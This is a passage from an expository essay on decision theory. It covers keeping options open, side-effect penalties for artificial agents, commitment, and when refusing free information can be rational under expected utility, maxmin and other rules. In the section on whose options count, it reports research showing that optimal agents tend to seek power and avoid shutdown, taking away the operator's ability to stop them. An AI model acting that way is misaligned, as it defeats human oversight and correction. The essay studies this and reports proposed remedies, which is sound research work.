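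The switching point therefore depends on how fast the sea might rise and on how much worse a flood would be than an idle barrier. A city with probabilities for the different rates could use the pathways map to set out the problem and sequential planning to find the best switching point, but without probabilities it would still need some rule for choosing between 10 and 30 centimetres. Mogensen and Thorstad accordingly group the pathways approach with tools that mainly help people frame and explore a decision. Such help can be valuable, since a city that never drew the map might sell the land it needs for the barrier.

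An adaptive plan also works only if somebody acts on the signals. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, say that wider use requires addressing governance problems such as long-term planning and funding. New Zealand has used the method for ten years, and *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025) still finds a gap between what people know about the effects of climate change and what they do to prepare for them. If the council in charge when the sea has risen by 30 centimetres has no money for a barrier, it can't build one, even if the plan includes it.

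### Measures for artificial agents

Researchers have built similar rules into artificial agents, because a designer can't list everything an agent should leave undamaged. A robot rewarded only for fetching a box quickly may knock over a vase on the way. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed reducing its reward according to relative reachability, which measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states:

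$$d(s,s')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\max\{R(s',x)-R(s,x),\,0\}$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a baseline state, $N$ is the number of states, and $R(s,x)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the agent can reach state $x$ from $s$.

Suppose the robot can stand in either of two places and the vase can be whole or broken, which gives four states. Breaking the vase puts two of them out of reach, so $d$ is 0.5. If the designer multiplies $d$ by 2, the robot loses 1 for breaking the vase and will break it only if the shortcut is worth more than 1. But if the designer distinguishes nine arrangements of the broken pieces, and the robot can rearrange them freely, there are 20 states and breaking the vase still puts only two out of reach. $d$ falls to 0.1 and the penalty to 0.2, although the damage is the same.

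Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. The agent estimates how well it could pursue each goal after an action and after doing nothing, and the penalty is based on the size of the differences. If breaking the vase lowers the attainable value of one goal from 8 to 0 and raises that of another from 5 to 6, the average change is 4.5. Gains count as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

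Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method later that year in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with only one randomly generated auxiliary goal. This is encouraging, since nobody had to specify what the agent should protect. However, a random goal can protect something only if damaging it changes how well the agent could pursue that goal, and damaging what people care about most may not. The choice and scale of the goals serve the same function as the weights in the robustness ratio.

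Both methods also need a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent irreversible changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops a man from eating his sushi. If the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt may then put it back, because the vase would have fallen off the end without the robot. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on removes this incentive, but the agent then has to predict the delayed effects of both the action and doing nothing.

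Doing nothing therefore does not always keep the most options open. The vase breaks if the robot leaves it on the belt, and the polluted lake may become unrecoverable while the government waits for a report. Bishop's plan for the condor included feeding the birds artificially and restricting the use of private land, and he warned that the species might already be past saving.

### When fewer options are better

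Some people will pay to have an option removed. In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a theory of such choices, in which a person values a menu at

$$V(A)=\max_{x\in A}\big[u(x)+v(x)\big]-\max_{y\in A}v(y)$$

where $u$ measures how good an item is by her considered judgement and $v$ measures how tempting it is. Suppose salad has $u=4$ and $v=0$, while cake has $u=0$ and $v=3$. A menu with only salad is worth 4. If the menu also has cake, she still chooses salad, but the menu is worth 1 because resisting the cake costs her 3. If the cake's temptation were 5, she would eat it and the menu would be worth 0.

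She violates Kreps's first condition because she prefers the smaller menu. Her choice is consistent with expected-utility theory if the outcomes include the effort of resisting. She may also want other choices, such as between fish and steak. Dekel and colleagues extend Kreps's model to people who prefer commitment in some contingencies, which allows one person to want both more main courses and no cake.

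Commitment can also be valuable to someone who feels no temptation. Suppose a company will build a mill worth an extra 0.5 to the government, but only if the government commits itself to the dam today. The mill raises the value of building today to 1.5, while waiting is still worth 1.35 with a discount factor of 0.9. The government gains by giving up its flexibility because the company responds to the commitment. A rule that always favours flexibility would recommend waiting, whereas sequential planning counts the company's response among the consequences of building.

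### Whose options count

Keeping options open for some people can restrict the options of others. A government that postpones a dam keeps its options open, but farmers in the valley can't tell whether to plant orchards or move away. Protecting the condor leaves later generations a choice about the species but prevents oil companies from using its nesting area. Counting the remaining options doesn't settle such conflicts, because someone has to decide how much each person's options matter.

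The same difficulty affects artificial agents. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep a range of options available. In some of these environments, shutdown would remove most of the agent's options, so the best policy for most reward functions is to avoid being switched off. An agent that protects its own flexibility may therefore take away its operator's power to stop it. One response is to penalise gains in the agent's ability, as attainable utility preservation does. In *Be Considerate* (2022), Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead changed the agent's reward to include the returns that others in the environment could expect after it acts. Their agent needs estimates of what those others want and a weight for each, so its designer must judge whose options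 matter.

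## Free information and consistency over time as a test of the rules

A planner who keeps her options open usually does so because she expects to learn something before she has to choose. It would be odd for her to follow a decision rule that required her to refuse that information when it was free. Many decision theorists therefore test a rule by asking whether someone who follows it would ever prefer to go without free information. In 1967, I. J. Good published a short proof that expected utility passes this test under certain conditions. Maxmin expected utility and several other rivals can fail it even when those conditions hold.

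### Good's theorem

Suppose a person can choose an act now, or observe a free signal first and then choose from the same acts. Let $P(s,e)$ be her probability that the state is $s$ and the signal is $e$, and let

$$g(a,e)=\sum_s P(s,e)\,u(a,s)$$

be the part of act $a$'s expected utility that comes from the cases in which she would observe $e$. If she chooses now, one act has to serve for every signal. If she looks first and updates by Bayes' rule, she can pick the act with the highest $g(a,e)$ for the signal she gets. Whichever act is best now, the best act for each signal contributes at least as much in that case, so

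$$\underbrace{\sum_e \max_a\, g(a,e)}_{\text{look, then choose}}\;\ge\;\underbrace{\max_a \sum_e g(a,e)}_{\text{choose now}}$$

The two sides are equal only if a single act is best after every signal she might get.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* describes a race between two horses. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so a gambler who thinks the horses equally likely to win does best not to bet. A free weather forecast will tell her which horse the conditions favour, and that horse will then have a three-quarters chance of winning. A bet on it is worth 25 cents on average, so she should listen to the forecast.

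Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, according to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, who also shows how little it needs. The person doesn't have to be able to describe the signal. She may glance at a blurred photograph and come away with different probabilities, as long as she trusts the change in advance. If $Q$ is a set of probabilities she might end up with, this means that for any hypothesis $H$

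$$P(H \mid P_{\text{later}}=Q)=Q(H)$$

The agent's current probability for each hypothesis, conditional on her later holding the probability function $Q$, equals the probability that $Q$ gives it. Ulysses didn't meet this condition. He expected the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were harmless, but he didn't treat that future belief as evidence that they were.

### What the theorem assumes

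The theorem assumes that the person's act neither influences the state nor gives evidence about it. It also assumes that she is certain she will update correctly and then choose the best act, and that nobody else reacts to what she learns. If there are infinitely many possibilities, her probabilities must also be countably additive: the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true must equal the sum of their separate probabilities.

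A person may refuse free information when his act gives evidence about the state, as in Newcomb's problem. A player can take an opaque box, or take it together with $1,000 in plain view. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected him to take only that box, and nothing if she expected him to take both. Evidential decision theory counts what an act indicates about the state, so if she is right 60 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth $600,000 and taking both is worth $401,000. Skyrms adds the offer of a free look inside the opaque box. A player who follows this theory would take both boxes whatever he saw, so he refuses to look. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, and Good's theorem holds for it. Looking can also change the state directly, as when Costello, in a film that Skyrms mentions, checks that a match is dry by lighting it.

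Neth focuses on the assumption that people trust their own updating. A person who always follows Bayes' rule may still not be certain that she will follow it next time, because that is an empirical question, and something like a stroke could prevent it. Suppose the gambler thinks there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that the forecast will confuse her into backing the wrong horse, a bet worth −$1.25. Listening is then worth $0.25-1.5\varepsilon$, so if $\varepsilon$ is above one in six, she should not listen if she is to maximise expected utility. Neth thinks this can explain why some people decline medical tests.

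Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that other people's reactions can make information harmful even if everyone updates perfectly. For illustration, suppose one of two farmers will harvest 100 and the other nothing, with equal odds, and each farmer's utility is the square root of what he ends up with. If they agree beforehand to share, each gets 50 and a utility of about 7.1. If a public forecast first reveals whose crop will fail, the lucky farmer won't agree to share, and each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is 5.

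In the unreviewed preprint *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, Kirk (2026) argues that permanent failure can have a similar effect. Suppose depositors will start a run that permanently closes their bank if their shared probability that it is sound falls below 0.5. The probability is now 0.6, so they leave their money in. A public report that is equally likely to raise the probability to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3 would close the bank half the time. Kirk concludes that a more precise signal makes collapse more likely and that the players may do better to keep it vague.

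The result concerns information that everyone shares, so it gives one person no reason to avoid learning something privately. It also depends on where the shared probability starts. If it starts at 0.4, the bank would fail without a report, and a report that might raise the probability to 0.6 could save it. Kirk's proof sketch treats the chance of survival as concave on both sides of the threshold, which can't be true if that chance drops suddenly there. The argument is more plausible for a system just on the safe side of the threshold, where Kirk expects most surviving systems to be.

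Countable additivity fails if someone thinks that a whole number has been picked at random, with every whole number equally likely. Each number must then have probability 0, and the zeros don't add up to 1. Suppose a gambler has this view of two numbers, $X$ and $Y$, and thinks each is equally likely to be the larger. A bet that wins 1 if $Y$ is larger and loses 2 otherwise is worth −0.5 to her, so she declines it. But only finitely many numbers are less than or equal to any given $X$, so once she learned $X$ she would be certain that $Y$ is larger and would take the bet. She should therefore pay up to 0.5 now not to be told $X$. A planner with a finite list of states doesn't face this problem.

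Even when all the assumptions hold for each signal, "always accept free information" can be a bad standing policy. Skyrms points out that under this policy, someone who could always postpone a decision and always had more free information to collect would never act.

### A signal that makes the odds less certain

Even when all the conditions hold, a maxmin chooser may refuse to look at free information. Suppose a bet wins or loses 1, and the chance of winning is known to be 0.9. Before the bet is settled, a light will show red or green, but nobody knows how often each colour appears or how it is related to the result.

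Before the light comes on, every distribution in the chooser's credal set gives a 0.9 chance of winning, so the bet is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and he would accept it. But in some of these distributions red appears a tenth of the time, and only when the bet loses, while in others it appears only when the bet wins. After either colour, the chance of winning can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, a widening that statisticians call dilation. The bet's lowest expected value is now −1, so he refuses it whichever colour he sees.

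If he looks he gets 0, and if he doesn't he gets 0.8, so he would pay up to 0.8 to keep the light covered. This is also a failure of dynamic consistency, because his best plan at the start was to accept whatever the colour, which was worth 0.8 under every distribution, but he is unwilling to carry it out after seeing either colour. He is worried about one distribution after red and a different one after green. No single distribution could justify both refusals, because the chances after red and after green have to average to 0.9.

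If he can't keep the light covered, he would rather commit to the bet now than leave the choice open, so the quasi-option value is −0.8. Under expected utility with Good's assumptions, the quasi-option value can't be negative.

Minimax regret does no better here. After either colour, accepting the bet would have an expected regret of 1 if the chance of winning were 0, and refusing it would have the same expected regret if the chance were 1. If the bet lost 1.1 instead of 1, it would be worth 0.79 before the signal, but someone who followed minimax regret and had to accept or refuse outright would refuse it after any signal.

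Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, compare such signals to a patient's address. A doctor choosing between treatments for flu and tuberculosis may know that tuberculosis is more common in some parts of the city but not know which parts. Many doctors would ignore the address. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring it gives the best worst-case result, judged before the doctor learns the address, if the credal set includes every possible link between address and disease and the payoff from each treatment depends only on the disease. In their numerical example, one of two outcomes has a known chance of one in three. Someone who ignores the signal predicts the more likely outcome and is wrong a third of the time, while a maxmin chooser who uses the signal tosses a coin and is wrong half the time.

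The harm from dilation depends on what else is known. If the two colours are equally common, all the losses could still fall on red, but they would make up only a fifth of the red cases. The chance of winning after seeing either colour is then between 0.8 and 1, and the bet is worth at least 0.6, so he still accepts it. With ten equally common colours, all the losses could fall on any one of them, so the chance of winning after seeing any given colour could again be anywhere from 0 to 1.

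A person with a single probability distribution avoids this problem. If she treats every possible link between colour and result symmetrically, seeing a single red light leaves her probability of winning the bet at 0.9. Under the uniform prior that Grünwald and Halpern examine, seeing one earlier bet win on red would raise her probability of winning after the next red to about 0.92. But they show that learning from a few cases with such a prior can lead to worse predictions than ignoring the signal, so her consistency doesn't guarantee good results.

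### Rules that give up independence

Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that violating the independence axiom also leads people to refuse free information. With Allais's hundred tickets, for example, many people choose the safer $2,400 when 66 of the tickets pay $2,400 under both options, but the riskier $2,500 when those 66 pay nothing.

Suppose someone with both preferences can learn beforehand whether her ticket is one of the 66. If it isn't, she must choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. If she would take the certain sum, then in the problem where the 66 tickets pay nothing, learning this leaves her with $2,400 on 34 tickets, the option she likes less. If she would take the gamble, then in the problem where the 66 tickets pay $2,400, learning this leaves her with the gamble she meant to reject. So in one of the two problems she would rather not know. The argument's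 only assumption is that her choice after the news depends solely on what can still happen.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows Allais's pattern. It starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person's function might be the square of the probability. With utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 for the three prizes, the certain $2,400 scores 0.9 and the gamble that pays on 99 tickets scores

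$$0.99^2\times0.9+0.33^2\times0.1\approx0.893$$

so she takes the certain sum. If she learns that her ticket isn't one of the 66, the gamble scores $(33/34)^2\approx0.942$ and she takes that instead. Looking therefore turns an option worth 0.9 into one worth 0.893.

The loss is small in this case, but Neth reports that Buchak considers such cases a serious drawback of her theory, and other philosophers have used them as an objection to it. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, instead argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can sometimes be commendable even on epistemic grounds.

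Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld wrote in 2008 that they knew of only one theory that never requires or permits someone to pay to avoid free data. That theory is expected utility with a single, countably additive prior whose probabilities sum to 1. They left open whether it is reasonable to demand that a theory rule out such payments.

### Committing to ignore the signal

The maxmin chooser in the dilation case would have lost nothing by looking if he could have trusted himself to accept the bet afterwards. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026), a preprint from July, states a theorem that, under maxmin, the value of information is never negative if the available policies include those that choose the same act whatever the signal. This is because choosing an act in advance and ignoring the signal guarantees the same value as choosing that act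 without the signal. Iskandar doesn't present the theorem as a new general result.

The condition is necessary in some cases. Suppose a bet wins 1 if a hidden card matches the colour of a light and loses 1 otherwise. Both colours are equally common, and as far as the chooser knows, the card and the light might always match or might never match. Refusing the bet is worth 0. If she had to bet when the light was one colour and refuse when it was the other, she would bet half the time and might lose every time she did, so her guaranteed value would be −1/2. If she can also ignore the light, she always refuses and gets 0.

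Iskandar applies the theorem to research funding, where an analyst is always free not to act on inconclusive evidence. That freedom is enough if a health authority publishes its decision rule before a trial and must follow it. If the authority instead applies maxmin afresh to its updated credal set when the results arrive, it may no longer want to ignore them, even if it is free to.

Maxmin can also exaggerate the value of information. In another of Iskandar's examples, one act wins 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, the other act does the reverse, and the chooser knows nothing about the probabilities of the states. Perfect information raises the guaranteed payoff from −1 to 1, so it is worth 2 to a maxmin chooser, although it would be worth at most 1 under any single distribution. If she may toss a coin to choose between the acts, she can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 without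 the information, and its value falls to 1.

### Three repairs and their costs

A maxmin chooser who knows how she will react can choose among the plans she expects to carry out, as Strotz's man did. In the dilation case she predicts that she would refuse the bet after either colour, so she avoids the light. She then carries out every plan she makes, but anyone who controls the light can charge her for keeping it covered.

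Under resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in 1990, she adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out. She looks, accepts the bet whatever the colour, and gets 0.8 on average without paying anyone. It is hard to explain why she should accept after seeing red, when her rule now values the bet at −1 and refusing at 0. She can say that the plan was good because it covered both colours. A critic will answer that green is no longer possible, so what she would have done after green shouldn't matter. She also has to decide which news the plan covers. If she notices that the red light comes on because someone has tampered with the bet, sticking to the plan would be foolish.

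Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 to restrict the credal set instead. Let $m$ be any admissible distribution over the signals, and for each signal $e$ let $q_e$ be any admissible distribution over the states after that signal. The set is rectangular if it contains every distribution

$$P(e,s)=m(e)\,q_e(s)$$

that one can build from such pieces. The worst case for the whole plan then consists of the worst cases after each signal, so working backwards with maxmin gives the same plan as choosing at the start.

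Rectangularity may force the set to include distributions that the evidence rules out. A chance of 0 is admissible after red and after green, so a rectangular set must include the distribution in which the bet never wins. The chooser now values the bet at −1 before the light comes on and refuses it at once. She is consistent, but her set no longer reflects the one thing she knew, that the bet wins nine times in ten. If the two colours are known to be equally common, the lowest chance of winning falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, and she still accepts. The set also depends on the signals she expects. If someone removes the light, she can go back to 0.9, so merely expecting an obscure signal can lower the value she places on a bet.

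| Approach | What the maxmin chooser does | Average payoff at a 0.9 chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Looks, then refuses | 0 | Abandons her best plan |
| Planning for her later self | Avoids looking, then accepts | 0.8 minus any payment | May pay for ignorance |
| Resolute choice | Looks, then accepts | 0.8 | Acts against her later ranking |
| Rectangular set | Refuses before looking | 0 | Disregards the known chance |

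Resolute choice gives the best result in this example, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with maxmin as a rule for each moment. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, look for a less demanding answer. They want to hold both that rational people may have imprecise beliefs and that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, and they prefer theories that merely permit avoiding free evidence to those that require it. For example, a rule might permit any act that is best under at least one distribution in the credal set. Whichever colour the chooser sees, this rule permits the bet, since the chance of winning may be above a half, so she is allowed to look and then accept. But it also permits her to refuse, so it gives her little help with the decision.

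### Is it irrational to refuse free information?

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein objected in 2009 to theories that allow for ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds illustrated by Ellsberg's urn problems. Such theories can justify refusing free information, which, they wrote, "most economists would consider absurd or irrational".

One reply is that the doctor who ignores an address seems to act sensibly. This doesn't answer the objection, because she has no reason to pay to avoid hearing the address when she can hear it and prescribe the same treatment.

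Another reply is that refusing information can be rational self-control, as it was when Ulysses protected himself from the Sirens' song. But Ulysses expected the song to corrupt his judgement, whereas the maxmin chooser expects to update exactly as her method requires. If she thinks the result will mislead her, she has a reason to change the method. The dilation case is therefore evidence against combining maxmin with separate updating of every distribution in the set. Someone could keep maxmin and give up that way of updating, as Grünwald and Halpern's doctor in effect does.

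Neth gives the most general reply to critics of the rival theories, who usually argue that rational people always accept free information, that expected utility implies this, and that the rivals don't. Neth denies the first two claims, because an expected-utility maximiser who isn't certain of her own updating may also have to refuse. So recommending a refusal isn't enough to show that a theory is wrong. But the theories still differ. The gambler at the racetrack would listen if she became certain that she would update correctly, while the maxmin chooser would still want the light covered. A critic can therefore restrict the test to people who are certain they will update correctly, and maxmin with an unrestricted credal set still fails it.

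### Agents whose values or awareness change

Good's proof uses the same utility function before and after the signal, so a person whose values may change can't rely on it, even if she follows expected utility. In the second period of the valley example, converting the land was worth 50, and leaving it wild was worth 90 if the plants were useful and 0 if not, with equal odds. Suppose the ministers could go on a free expedition to find out. If their values stayed fixed, the expedition would be worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70, compared with 50 for converting the land without looking. But they might come to love the wilderness and preserve it whatever they found, which by their present values would be worth 45. If the probability of this is $c$, the expedition is worth $70-25c$, which is less than the value of converting the land immediately if $c$ is above 0.8.

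The ministers are much like someone deciding whether to let another person learn something before that person chooses. Good showed in 1974 that his argument doesn't extend to such decisions. The ministers' refusal isn't evidence against expected utility, so it would be unfair to count a similar refusal against a rival rule. The test is fair only if the person expects to judge the results by the same values afterwards.

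Changes in awareness raise a different problem, because the theorem compares acts and states already on the person's list, and condition M concerns hypotheses she can already describe. London and Mohseni discuss two principles that Steele and Stefánsson proposed in 2021 to extend this kind of trust. Under the first, a person's present probabilities should equal the average of those she expects to hold after any growth in awareness she anticipates. Under the second, she shouldn't expect her ranking of the options to change. London and Mohseni's own theorem about reflecting on one's values relies on a similar assumption.

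These principles give a reason to welcome some discoveries in advance. If the conservationist expects to learn mostly bad things about the moth, she should already rate it lower, and then she has no reason to avoid her colleague's question. A person who doesn't suspect any gaps in her list has no such expectation. After a discovery, we can still compare rules for revising her probabilities, but the early industrialists could not have calculated beforehand whether learning about the greenhouse effect would be worth anything to them.
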